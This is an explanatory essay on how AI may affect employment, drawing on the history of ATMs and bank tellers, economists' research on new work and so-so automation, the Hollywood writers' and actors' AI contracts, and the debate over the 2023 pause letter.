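Economists' favourite modern example is the cash machine, or ATM, which US banks began to install in the 1970s. *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026) reports that a transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller. Bessen found that the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Banks opened 43 per cent more branches in cities because each had become cheaper to run. The remaining tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers and selling them loans and other services.

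The new branches did not quite make up for the smaller staff at each branch. With 65 per cent as many tellers per branch and 43 per cent more branches, banks would have employed about 93 per cent of the original number of tellers. The total still rose over the longer period, so something else must have helped, such as a growing population. Looser banking laws also encouraged banks to open branches, so even the 43 per cent increase was not all due to the ATM.

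The number of tellers fell sharply after 2010. In the table, the 1970 and 2010 totals come from the University of Michigan's Ford School, the 2025 and 2035 totals from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the full-time figures from Oks.

| Year | All US tellers | Full-time tellers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | – |
| 2010 | about 600,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | – | 235,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
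| 2025 | 339,200 | – |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | – |

The totals imply that teller employment fell by more than 40 per cent between 2010 and 2025. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the fall since 2010 at nearly 30 per cent. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but job advertisements for tellers fell by almost two-thirds.

Oks blames the smartphone. ATMs did some of a teller's tasks, but branches still needed people for the others. Banking apps let customers pay in cheques at home, and many stopped visiting branches. The number of branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2009. AI could affect a law firm in either of these ways. If the firm uses AI to draft contracts, it still needs lawyers for the rest of the work, but a client who gets a good contract directly from a chatbot may not need the firm.

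People still tell the first half of the story on its own. US Vice-President J. D. Vance told the New York Times that there were more bank tellers than when the ATM was invented. Oks says this is wrong, but the totals suggest that Vance was narrowly right if the comparison is with 1970. Vance left out the fall in teller numbers from their peak, and total US employment has roughly doubled since 1970. In August 2026 Schickling (2026), the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, used the example in Fortune to argue against predictions that jobs are "going away for good".

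By 2023 US banks had eliminated a large share of teller jobs, but unemployment was still at its lowest since 1969, so the decline in tellers does not refute the optimists' claim about the whole economy. The decline does show that an occupation can survive one machine for forty years and then shrink quickly because of another.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

New kinds of work also appear, and the US Census Bureau has recorded many of them. Americans describe their jobs to the bureau in their own words, and its staff classify the answers with an index of about 35,000 job titles. When staff notice enough people with a job missing from the index, managers can add it. The bureau had added "airplane designer" by 1950, "mental-health counselor" by 1970, "artificial intelligence specialist" by 2000 and "sommelier" by 2010.

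In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Chin and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and removed job titles that only reworded old ones. They estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked under job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in factory production.

The 60 per cent is approximate because the bureau does not record how many people hold each title. If 40 of the 100 titles in an occupation were new, Autor and colleagues assumed that 40 per cent of its workers held them. They could check this against detailed records only for 1940. In that year, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the number rose less than the assumption implies, so the estimate may be too high. But the index still lists many titles that are no longer in use, which makes the new share look smaller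 than it is.

Hatzius and colleagues cited an earlier version of this work and made it sound stronger. They wrote that 60 per cent of workers had occupations that did not exist in 1940, and that the "technology-driven creation of new positions" explained over 85 per cent of job growth since then. But a new title is often a specialised form of an old job, such as fingernail technician. Many new titles, such as tattooer and drama therapist, owe little to technology, and Autor and colleagues found that changes in the population create new titles too. If nobody had invented these jobs, many of the people in them would probably have worked in older ones, so the 60 per cent is not the share of workers whom new work saved from unemployment.

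Autor and colleagues also asked whether new work has kept up with automation. They used software to compare the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks its workers do. A patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, counted as augmenting the work of nail technicians, while one for a mail-processing machine counted as automation. Occupations with more augmenting patents gained new job titles and jobs, while those with more automating patents lost jobs and gained no extra titles.

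The table gives the change in an occupation's employment per decade that goes with 10 per cent more patents of each type.

| Type of patent | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmenting | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Automating | −0.03% (could be zero) | −0.20% |

Automation did more damage after 1980 and augmentation helped less, but these figures are correlations. To estimate cause and effect, Autor and colleagues looked at patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. Those estimates changed in the same directions after 1980, but they are too imprecise to show on their own that the two periods differ. Autor and colleagues also warn that their measures are too new for firm conclusions. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar result from industry data, though, which makes the finding more credible.

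The new work has also become less evenly spread. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid office and factory jobs. Since 1980, it has mostly been in well-paid professions for graduates and in low-paid personal and health services for people without degrees. These findings support the claim that new work keeps appearing, but they count against the hope that it will automatically be as plentiful or well paid as the work it replaces.

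### Slow adoption and Andreessen's regulated economy

Even a technology that eventually eliminates an occupation need not put many people out of work if employers adopt it slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the United States to have 44,700 fewer bank tellers in 2035 than in 2025. It also expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change occupation. Banks could make the whole reduction without dismissing anyone by leaving about one vacancy in six unfilled.

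Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to spread gradually. US productivity growth took off about 20 years after the invention of the electric motor and of the personal computer, when roughly half of businesses had adopted each technology. Goldman Sachs later forecast that AI would begin to measurably affect US output in 2027. The journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly pointed out in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (April 2023) that computers and smartphones had changed health care, education, housing and transport only modestly.

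In March 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took this reasoning to an extreme in *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, an essay on his blog, pmarca. He accepted the usual economic arguments against technological unemployment but thought he did not need them, because "AI is already illegal for most of the economy".

Andreessen started from a chart showing that televisions, toys and other lightly regulated products had become cheaper in the US, while education, health care and housing had become more expensive. He blamed regulation, licensing and cartels for keeping new technology out of the expensive sectors. He argued that as prices rise in those sectors and fall elsewhere, the expensive sectors take up a growing share of the economy, until almost everyone works in them. He concluded that AI could not then raise unemployment much, even if the Luddites were right this time. In *Followup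 To Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* he called most future jobs "totally safe from AI" and admitted that the same regulation was terrible for consumers.

His argument relies on regulation protecting old jobs rather than on new ones appearing, so it would hold even if AI could do everything. But he exaggerates what regulation does. The law restricts who may treat patients or award degrees, but it rarely stops a hospital from using AI to send bills or a university from using it to answer applicants. Hatzius and colleagues rated this kind of office work as the most exposed to AI. Rising prices also don't prove that the law has kept technology out. Haircuts and piano lessons take as long as they did fifty years ago, and their prices rise because barbers and teachers could earn more elsewhere.

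Employers can also adopt a technology slowly but dismiss people in bursts. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Workers who lose their jobs in a recession have to look for new ones when few employers are hiring.

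### How long workers waited

Even where new work appeared, better pay often came much later. Bessen links the long stagnation of factory wages in the Industrial Revolution to a lack of standardised skills and training. He argues that, with new technology in general, skills learned at one employer are often worth little to another until they are standardised, so employers have no reason to compete for the people who have them.

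He sees the same problem among graphic designers, who had to move from print to websites and then to phones. The best taught themselves and earned salaries of $100,000 or more, but the median designer's pay had stagnated for 30 years. Ilzetzki and Jain also cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that the parts of the United States most exposed to industrial robots in the 1990s and 2000s lost jobs and wages.

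Like the cloth finishers of 1811, someone who loses a trade in middle age may stop working before pay recovers and be poorer for life. This could happen even if the economists on the CfM-CEPR panel are right about the unemployment rate.

### If AI can do the new work too

None of this evidence answers Susskind's objection that AI may take the new tasks too, because it all comes from periods when machines could do only some of what people do. The census job titles cover only new work that people did, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure new tasks that went to machines.

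Oks accepts the objection, although he does not expect mass job losses soon. In a passage reproduced by (Roughly) Daily, he says it is not worth "leaning on the history of past technologies for comfort". He is optimistic because he thinks employers will keep people for as long as people and AI together produce more than AI alone. He expects that advantage to last for some time because companies have built their procedures around human workers.

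The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a fuller version of this reply in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly even when technology improves quickly. Lichtenberg reports that Narayanan compares a job to a sandwich whose meat shrinks while its bun grows, because AI does more of the central task and people do more supervising and checking. Narayanan also compares AI to the cranes that lift steel for skyscrapers, which people still build.

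The need for supervision is a good reason to expect people to keep working alongside AI that makes mistakes. The reason is weaker if the AI makes fewer mistakes than its human supervisor, since another AI could then do the checking. Some customers and courts would still want a person to take responsibility, but one person can do so for a great deal of work.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has since also made the optimists' argument that if AI takes over nine-tenths of a job, everyone can work on the remaining tenth. A worker who does only a tenth of each job can do ten times as many, so everyone stays employed if customers want ten times as much. They might want that much more software, but probably not ten times as many tax returns.

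The French economist Philippe Aghion and his co-authors are more optimistic. In Project Syndicate's *What AI Means for Growth and Jobs* (2025), they reject the view that AI will raise productivity only moderately while clearly reducing employment, and say that empirical studies suggest otherwise. Much of this research compares firms and has often found that those that adopt AI go on to employ more people.

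Such findings show that a firm can automate tasks and still grow, but they don't show what happens to total employment. Suppose two accountancy firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, lowers its prices, wins customers from the other and grows to 120, while its rival shrinks to 60. Together they now employ 20 fewer people. Firms that were already growing may also be more likely to buy AI.

Berger's position in October 2026 was close to that of the 2023 panel. He was "reasonably confident" that AI would not cause persistent mass unemployment, which he defined as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009 to 2013 and longer-lasting. He still expected years or decades of often very unpleasant changes, with falling wages for many affected workers. US unemployment was between about 7 and 10 per cent from 2009 to 2013, so AI could push it to 8 per cent for three years without proving him wrong.

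## The case that the effect on jobs depends on choices

Some people in the 2023 debate thought that neither mass unemployment nor a renewal of work was inevitable, although most treated the outcome as something to forecast. In this view, companies could design and use AI to replace workers or to make them more valuable, and governments and unions could influence which they did. The best-known statement of this position is *Power and Progress*, a May 2023 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Acemoglu had helped to build the task model, and Johnson is a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

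### Why productivity gains may not reach workers

In the book, Acemoglu and Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that new technology raises productivity and that wages then follow. Better ploughs and mills raised output in medieval Europe, but the peasants who made up most of the population gained little because lords and the church took the surplus. The cotton gin, invented in the 1790s to separate cotton fibre from seed, enriched planters in the American South, who then expanded slavery. Wages did rise with productivity in later nineteenth-century Britain and in the United States after the Second World War. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this partly to technology that created new tasks for people and partly to workers' growing power, through unions and the vote, to claim a share of the gains.

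In *Rebalancing AI*, an article adapted from the book, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) explain that the bandwagon leaves out marginal productivity, which is how much one more worker would add to output. Productivity usually means output per worker, but an employer deciding whether to hire cares about marginal productivity.

Suppose 100 people in a warehouse pack 10,000 parcels a day, and an extra packer would add another 100. The owner then installs robots that pack the same number and need only 20 people to look after them. Output per worker rises from 100 parcels to 500. But an extra person would now add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one or to raise anyone's pay.

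Other inventions raise marginal productivity, such as software that helps a car mechanic work more precisely. Acemoglu and Johnson think new tasks matter even more. Henry Ford's factories automated much of car making from the 1910s, but they also needed designers, machine operators and clerks, and cheap cars created work in oil, steel and retail. Acemoglu and Johnson date the slowdown in new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo had found to after about 1970.

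In a statement published by US senator Chuck Schumer's office, Acemoglu called automation the most important cause of the rise in inequality since 1980, ahead of globalisation and changes in labour market institutions. This ranking matters for AI because, if weaker unions were the main cause, stronger ones might restore workers' share of income whatever kind of machines companies buy.

### So-so automation

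Acemoglu and Johnson worry most about "so-so automation", their term for machines that are just good enough to replace people but save too little money to create much work elsewhere. Their example is the self-checkout till, which replaces cashiers mainly by having customers scan their own shopping and hardly makes groceries cheaper.

The table compares two hypothetical machines for a supermarket that sells £10 million of goods a year and pays its cashiers £25,000 each. With either machine, the supermarket needs six fewer cashiers.

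| Invented example | So-so machine | Much cheaper machine |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved per year | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Cost of the machine per year | £140,000 | £30,000 |
| Net saving | £10,000 | £120,000 |
| Cut in the price of a £100 shop, if customers get the whole saving | 10p | £1.20 |
| Most jobs at £25,000 that the saving could pay for elsewhere | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The supermarket gains from buying either machine, and six cashiers lose their jobs either way. With the so-so machine, customers' extra spending creates less than half a job elsewhere. The money spent on the machine also pays people who build and repair it, so the real difference between the two machines is smaller than the last row shows.

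A so-so machine such as a self-checkout may even waste labour. If customers make 200,000 trips a year and spend an extra minute scanning on each, they do about 3,300 hours of unpaid work, roughly what two full-time cashiers do in a year, and none of it appears in the supermarket's accounts.

### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, had argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI researchers were pursuing the wrong goal. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could imitate a person well enough to fool a questioner. Brynjolfsson thought that many researchers had since treated matching people as the goal of the whole field. He argued that this leads to machines that substitute for people, instead of machines that make people more useful by doing what they can't.

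He illustrates this with Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth. If Daedalus had built robots that could do every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, pottery and tunics, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the rise in living standards since then has come from things nobody could make before.

Brynjolfsson's main concern is workers' bargaining power. Workers can bargain because their employer would lose something if they left. Suppose a designer using an AI tool earns a firm £900 a day, and the tool alone would earn it £300. The firm would lose £600 a day without her, so she can bargain for up to that much. The developer then improves the tool until it earns £1,000 with her and £900 alone. She is more productive than before, but she can now bargain for at most £100. Her pay can fall even if the firm never dismisses anyone, because it could now replace her with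 the tool and lose little.

Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because he fears that people who lose economic power will also lose political power, and will then be unable to change their situation. He thinks technologists, business leaders and policymakers all have too strong an incentive to automate. He doesn't oppose all automation, but he expects AI that augments people to create more value in the long run. In December 2023, according to Finance & Development, the IMF's magazine, he and Gabriel Unger described "forks in the road" that could lead to good or bad results for the economy.

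### Proposals for pro-worker AI

In September 2023 Acemoglu, Johnson and the labour economist David Autor, their colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned the argument into policy proposals in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* They say that companies automate for reasons beyond productivity. A manager can easily show that a machine saves wages, while the return on training people is uncertain. Automation also lets companies avoid pay complaints and unions. In the authors' view, the industry's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) also directs research towards replacing people.

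They also reject the idea that AI will reduce inequality by displacing well-paid professionals. They argue that an accountant who loses her job will compete for less well-paid work and push down wages there. They would rather use AI to help people with less training do more expert work. It could help an electrician diagnose a rare fault, or a nurse treat conditions that now need a doctor.

They recommend five policies to the US government:

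- Tax the employment of people and the ownership of equipment and software at equal rates.
- Limit the surveillance of workers through health and safety rules, and find ways to give workers a say in how AI develops.
- Fund research into AI that complements people, which private companies neglect.
- Set up a centre of AI expertise to advise regulators and other officials.
- Use that expertise to judge whether AI products sold as helping teachers or health workers are good enough for public schools and health programmes.

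The tax proposal could change whether a firm replaces a worker with a machine. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year before tax, and a machine that does the same job costs $55,000. If the government taxes wages at 25 per cent and equipment at 5 per cent, the worker costs the firm $62,500 and the machine $57,750. The firm buys the machine, even though it costs more before tax. With a 15 per cent tax on both, the worker costs $57,500 and the machine $63,250, so the firm keeps the worker.

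Equal taxes would therefore prevent some so-so automation without officials having to identify it. They would not stop a firm from buying a machine that costs $30,000. A higher tax on software would fall on the nurse's diagnostic tool as well as on the program that replaces a clerk. Lowering the tax on wages would avoid that problem, but the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson add that consumers should own their data and that governments should tax digital advertising. In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) consider a longer list of nine policy directions, including strengthening competition law and giving workers intellectual property rights over their expertise.

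They also became stricter about what counts as helping workers. In 2023 they had pointed to early experiments in which AI assistants helped the weakest workers most. In the 2026 paper they distinguish five kinds of technology, and separate tools that bring novices closer to experts from tools that create new tasks. Only technology that creates new tasks is "unambiguously pro-worker" in their view, because it increases demand for new human expertise. Satellite navigation shows why they might hesitate over tools that help novices. It let any careful driver find an address in London, which helped new drivers but hurt taxi drivers who had spent years memorising the streets.

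### What the writers won

Hollywood screenwriters were already bargaining over such questions. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), went on strike on 2 May 2023 against the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios and streaming companies. The strike was largely about pay. The guild valued its demands at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million (WGA, 2023).

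The guild demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that its output not count as source material, and that studios not train it on members' scripts. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about advances in technology. Coyle (2023) reports in *Hollywood screenwriters’ deal hints at future labor battles* that the studios wanted to leave the subject until 2026.

Writers' pay depends partly on whether a script is based on "source material." Under the rules at the time, a television writer whose episode was based on existing material received about two-thirds of the full fixed payment for reuse, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. Writers also earn less for rewriting a script than for creating one. A studio could therefore have generated a poor script with a chatbot and hired a writer to fix it at the lower rate. In August, according to ABC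 News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023), the studios promised that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, but the guild rejected the offer.

The strike lasted 148 days. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that under the September agreement, AI does not count as a writer. If a studio gives someone an AI-generated screenplay to work on, it must disclose this and pay that person as the first writer. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't make them use it.

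These terms allow AI in the writing process but remove one of the main ways to save money with it. They give writers some say over whether to use it, much as Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu would want. But they don't guarantee how many writers a studio employs, and one writer using AI might do the work of two. The guild had demanded a minimum number of writers on each series, which would have addressed that danger more directly. The studios refused in May, and the final contract included lower minimums.

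The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts they owned. The guild reserved only the right to argue that existing contracts or the law prohibited it. The media executive Barry Diller, whom Coyle quotes, said the writers had ended up with a paragraph that "protected nothing from no one". His criticism was fair about AI training but too harsh about the writers' pay.

### What the actors won

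The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the writers on strike on 14 July, the first time in more than 60 years that both unions had been on strike together. Actors worried about digital replicas, which are computer copies of a performer's face, body or voice. The union wanted studios to get informed consent and pay fairly whenever they made a replica or used AI to change a performance substantially.

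The union and the studios disagree about what the studios had offered. According to Gizmodo, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said at the press conference announcing the strike that the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever without consent. Four days later, SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) gave the figure as half a day's pay. In AMPTP's *Statement from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* (2023), the studios replied that they had offered to require consent and payment for any later use, including for background actors. They were describing their "current" proposal, so they may have improved an earlier one. Neither side's account shows when each set of terms was offered.

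Members ratified a contract on 5 December with 78 per cent of the vote. A studio must ask for an actor's consent at least 48 hours before a scan, or when it hires the actor if that is later, and describe how it will use the replica. It needs new consent to use the replica in another project or in a different way. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* reports that actors are also paid for the days they would have worked had a replica not replaced them. Critics objected to the exceptions, which covered nearly anything done after filming.

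Consent also protects some actors better than others. According to SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Consent* (2024), a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A star can refuse and keep the part, but a background actor who is easy to replace probably can't.

The contract was weaker still on synthetic performers, which AI generates without copying any particular actor. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence Terms of SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract* (2023), a studio that used one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any". If the studio broke this rule, the union could claim only money. Actors earn nothing from a synthetic performer unless the union obtains a payment, whereas a replica earns the original actor a fee.

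### The 2026 contracts

Both unions negotiated new four-year contracts in 2026 without striking. Writers approved theirs on 24 April. The actors' vote ended on 4 June with 91 per cent in favour, though only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted, according to the Associated Press (2026).

| Issue | 2023 contracts | Main changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by AI | Studio must disclose them and pay the human as first writer | None |
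| Training AI on scripts or performances | Left open | Studio must tell the union if it licenses them to outside AI developers, and discuss the deal on request |
| Replicas that speak another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the actor could refuse to work and the use requires consent |
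| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Must also bring "significant additional value" |

The writers gained little on AI. Studios must now tell the guild about licences for training commercial systems, but the guild cannot block a licence or claim a share of the proceeds. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract summary fairly light on the subject. The writers' priority was their health fund. A shortage of work had strained the fund, and the AI terms of 2023 did not guarantee enough jobs. WGA East says the negotiators accepted a fourth year on the contract in return for larger contributions to the fund.

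The actors gained more. Their union had been expected to ask for a payment nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund the amount a union member would have earned in the role. This resembles taxing people and machines equally, but it would have gone further by removing all the savings on wages. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios refused to consider it because their use of such performers was still hypothetical.

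Under the contract, a producer must show that a synthetic performer adds significant value compared with both a human actor and a digital replica of one. Crabtree-Ireland expects the bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month, a delay that could itself discourage producers. But the contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means.

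The penalty has also become stronger. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the union may now seek more in damages than the actor would have earned. Suppose an actor costs $20,000 and a synthetic performer $2,000, and there is an even chance that the union wins a claim. If damages equal the actor's pay, breaking the rule costs the producer $12,000 on average, which is still less than hiring the actor. Hiring the actor would be cheaper only if damages exceeded $36,000.

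### Can anyone tell which AI will help?

Governments can favour pro-worker AI only if they can recognise it. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, a response to the 2026 proposals, the economist Joshua Gans doubted that anyone knows what the term means. He, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb had already argued in *The Turing Transformation* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another person's work. For example, satellite navigation automated taxi drivers' rare skill of knowing the routes, which made it possible for many others to drive for a living.

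It can be hard to predict whether a technology will help workers. An official asked in 1975 whether the cash machine was pro-worker would probably have said no, yet the number of bank tellers grew for decades. The same product can also help some workers while replacing others. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that schools could use AI tutors to help teachers or to employ fewer of them.

They concede that "it is hard to target human-complementary work in the abstract". They propose starting with education, health care and skilled trades, where they already see good opportunities, and holding competitions like those that the US defence research agency DARPA ran for self-driving cars. This approach would help to produce useful tools, but it wouldn't control how employers used them. The difficulty has grown since 2023, because developers now sell general models that can be used both to advise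 nurses and to replace call-centre workers. Equal taxes, worker representation and union contracts are less vulnerable to Gans's objection than research grants are, because they don't require anyone to predict the effects of a design.

### Competition and the cost of steering

A company may have little choice but to automate if its rivals do. If it keeps its staff while a competitor halves its costs, it may lose its customers, and its staff would then lose their jobs anyway. Hollywood dealt with this by binding the major studios to rules at the same time, so that none could undercut the others by ignoring them. A law can similarly bind all the companies in a country.

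Such rules apply only within the contract or country that sets them. In 2023 SAG-AFTRA was already complaining that singers' work was going abroad and to non-union performers because of studios' budgets. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, so most have no equivalent of the WGA to bargain for them. Countries that restrict automation could also lose exports to countries that don't. That risk matters less for nursing, teaching and repairs, which people mostly need close to home, and Acemoglu and colleagues concentrate on that kind of work.

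Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected that the writers' deal would hurt growth. According to Coyle, he wrote that by banning productive tools "we are consigning ourselves to stagnation". The deal didn't ban AI, but his concern applies to any policy that slows its use. Acemoglu and Johnson can reply that giving up so-so automation would sacrifice little growth, since by definition it adds little to productivity. They also expect AI that complements people to raise productivity more.

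But a machine that is so-so at first can improve. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say that AI automation could bring sizeable gains as costs fall and reliability improves. A tax or contract that discourages a mediocre early version may also delay a better later one.

The cost of delaying AI depends on how much it adds to growth. If Hatzius and colleagues were right that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, a policy that held it back completely for two years would leave output about 3 per cent lower than otherwise. On Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66 per cent over ten years, the loss would be about 0.1 per cent. His low forecast therefore implies that the policies he proposes would cost little. AI has improved a lot since he made that forecast, so the true cost is probably higher, but so is the number of workers who might need protection.

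Steering also works only if people still have something to add. If AI could do every new task better and more cheaply than a person, as Korinek and Susskind think possible, no design could make human work more valuable. Rules like Hollywood's would then preserve jobs only by keeping out AI that could do the work better. The more important choice would be whether to build such AI at all. The open letter of March 2023 calling for a pause included job losses among its concerns.

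## Jobs in the dispute over whether to build human-level AI

Most economists in the 2023 debate assumed that AI would keep improving and asked how it would affect jobs. In an open letter that March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, asked whether companies should build much more capable AI at all. It named the end of paid work as one of the dangers, and people have disagreed since then about how much weight to give it.

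### The pause letter

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted them to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

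The institute asked its readers four questions, the second of which was "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" It also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. It wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

Employers usually automate separately, to keep up with their rivals, and nobody votes on it. But they can only buy what someone has developed. Once a company has trained an AI that can do nearly any job for less than a worker's wage, most employers will use it. So the decision to train the AI matters more than any employer's decision to buy it, which is a good reason to address the few companies that can train such systems.

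A government would face a harder question than this one, because it would have to decide which jobs to automate. Few people want to automate every fulfilling job, but few would object to automating some dull or dangerous ones. The institute did not suggest how to choose. Its only economic demand, at the end of a list of policies, was for well-funded institutions to cope with the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI would cause.

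A six-month pause would also have done little for jobs. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that it did not want to withdraw systems already on the market, such as GPT-4. The institute had cited the exposure study by Eloundou and colleagues as evidence of AI's risks, but every task that the study's raters thought a chatbot could speed up would have stayed exposed during the pause. A pause could have protected workers only from later models, and only if somebody had used the time to prepare for them.

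In interviews and questionnaires, 37 signers explained why they had signed the letter. Many neither expected nor wanted the laboratories to pause, and extinction was often not their main worry, but all were concerned about how many jobs AI would displace and how quickly. They were a tiny share of the signers, so the rest may have thought differently. But their answers suggest that some supporters cared more about jobs than the letter's single question on the subject implies.

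No leading company announced a pause. Musk himself launched an AI company, xAI, in July 2023, and in November he told Sunak that no job would be needed.

### OpenAI's charter

The institute had public evidence that companies wanted to build AI that could do most jobs. OpenAI's 2018 charter states that aim and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

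In its charter, OpenAI defined success as building AI that does paid work better than people, whereas most inventors who displace workers do so as a side effect of making something cheaper. OpenAI also promised to use its influence over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power. If another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter contains no plan for paying people who can no longer earn a wage.

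A machine that outperforms people does not necessarily replace them, though it can push their pay very low, as in the earlier example of drawings and letters. The definition of AGI is also ambiguous, because "most" work could mean most jobs or most of what employers pay for. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who earn £20,000 and 40 lawyers who earn £60,000. An AI that outperforms only the lawyers can do 40 per cent of the jobs, which account for 67 per cent of wages (£2.4 million of £3.6 million). It would count as AGI only if work is measured by wages, and all the cleaners would still have jobs.

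In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles put less weight on a future AGI and more on present problems.

### Workers already harmed

Some of the sharpest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers whose work the institute had cited in it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the institute's proposals, such as watermarking AI-generated media. But in a statement quoted in the Fox Business article *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and drew attention to imagined "powerful digital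 minds".

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It calls for regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have".

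Exploitation of workers is a separate concern from unemployment. AI companies need people to label examples and check what their models produce. A contractor for OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid it. In the task model, such work counts as a new task, and these jobs would count as a gain in a forecast of total employment, however badly they paid.

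In September 2023 a group of American lawmakers led by Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senator Edward Markey took up this complaint. They wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, demanding answers about "underpaid, overworked" data workers, according to the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (2023).

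The institute replied in its FAQs that it was also concerned about present harms, including those to labour, and that people could work on both. That is true in principle, but the two sides disagreed about whom to regulate. If a bank replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot, Bender and her co-authors would hold both the bank and the chatbot's developer accountable. A limit on training more powerful models would not affect that bank, while a rule about dismissals would do little to prepare for an AI that could do every job the dismissed staff might move to.

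Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* continues the critics' argument, complaining that talk of superintelligence turns worker displacement and other immediate questions into abstract philosophy. *Position: AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) tries to connect job loss with AI safety. It treats automation that outpaces society's ability to adapt as a safety risk, alongside damage to learning and to the livelihoods of people whose copyrighted work trains the models. It recommends support for displaced workers and a royalty system for creative work.

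### Extinction without jobs

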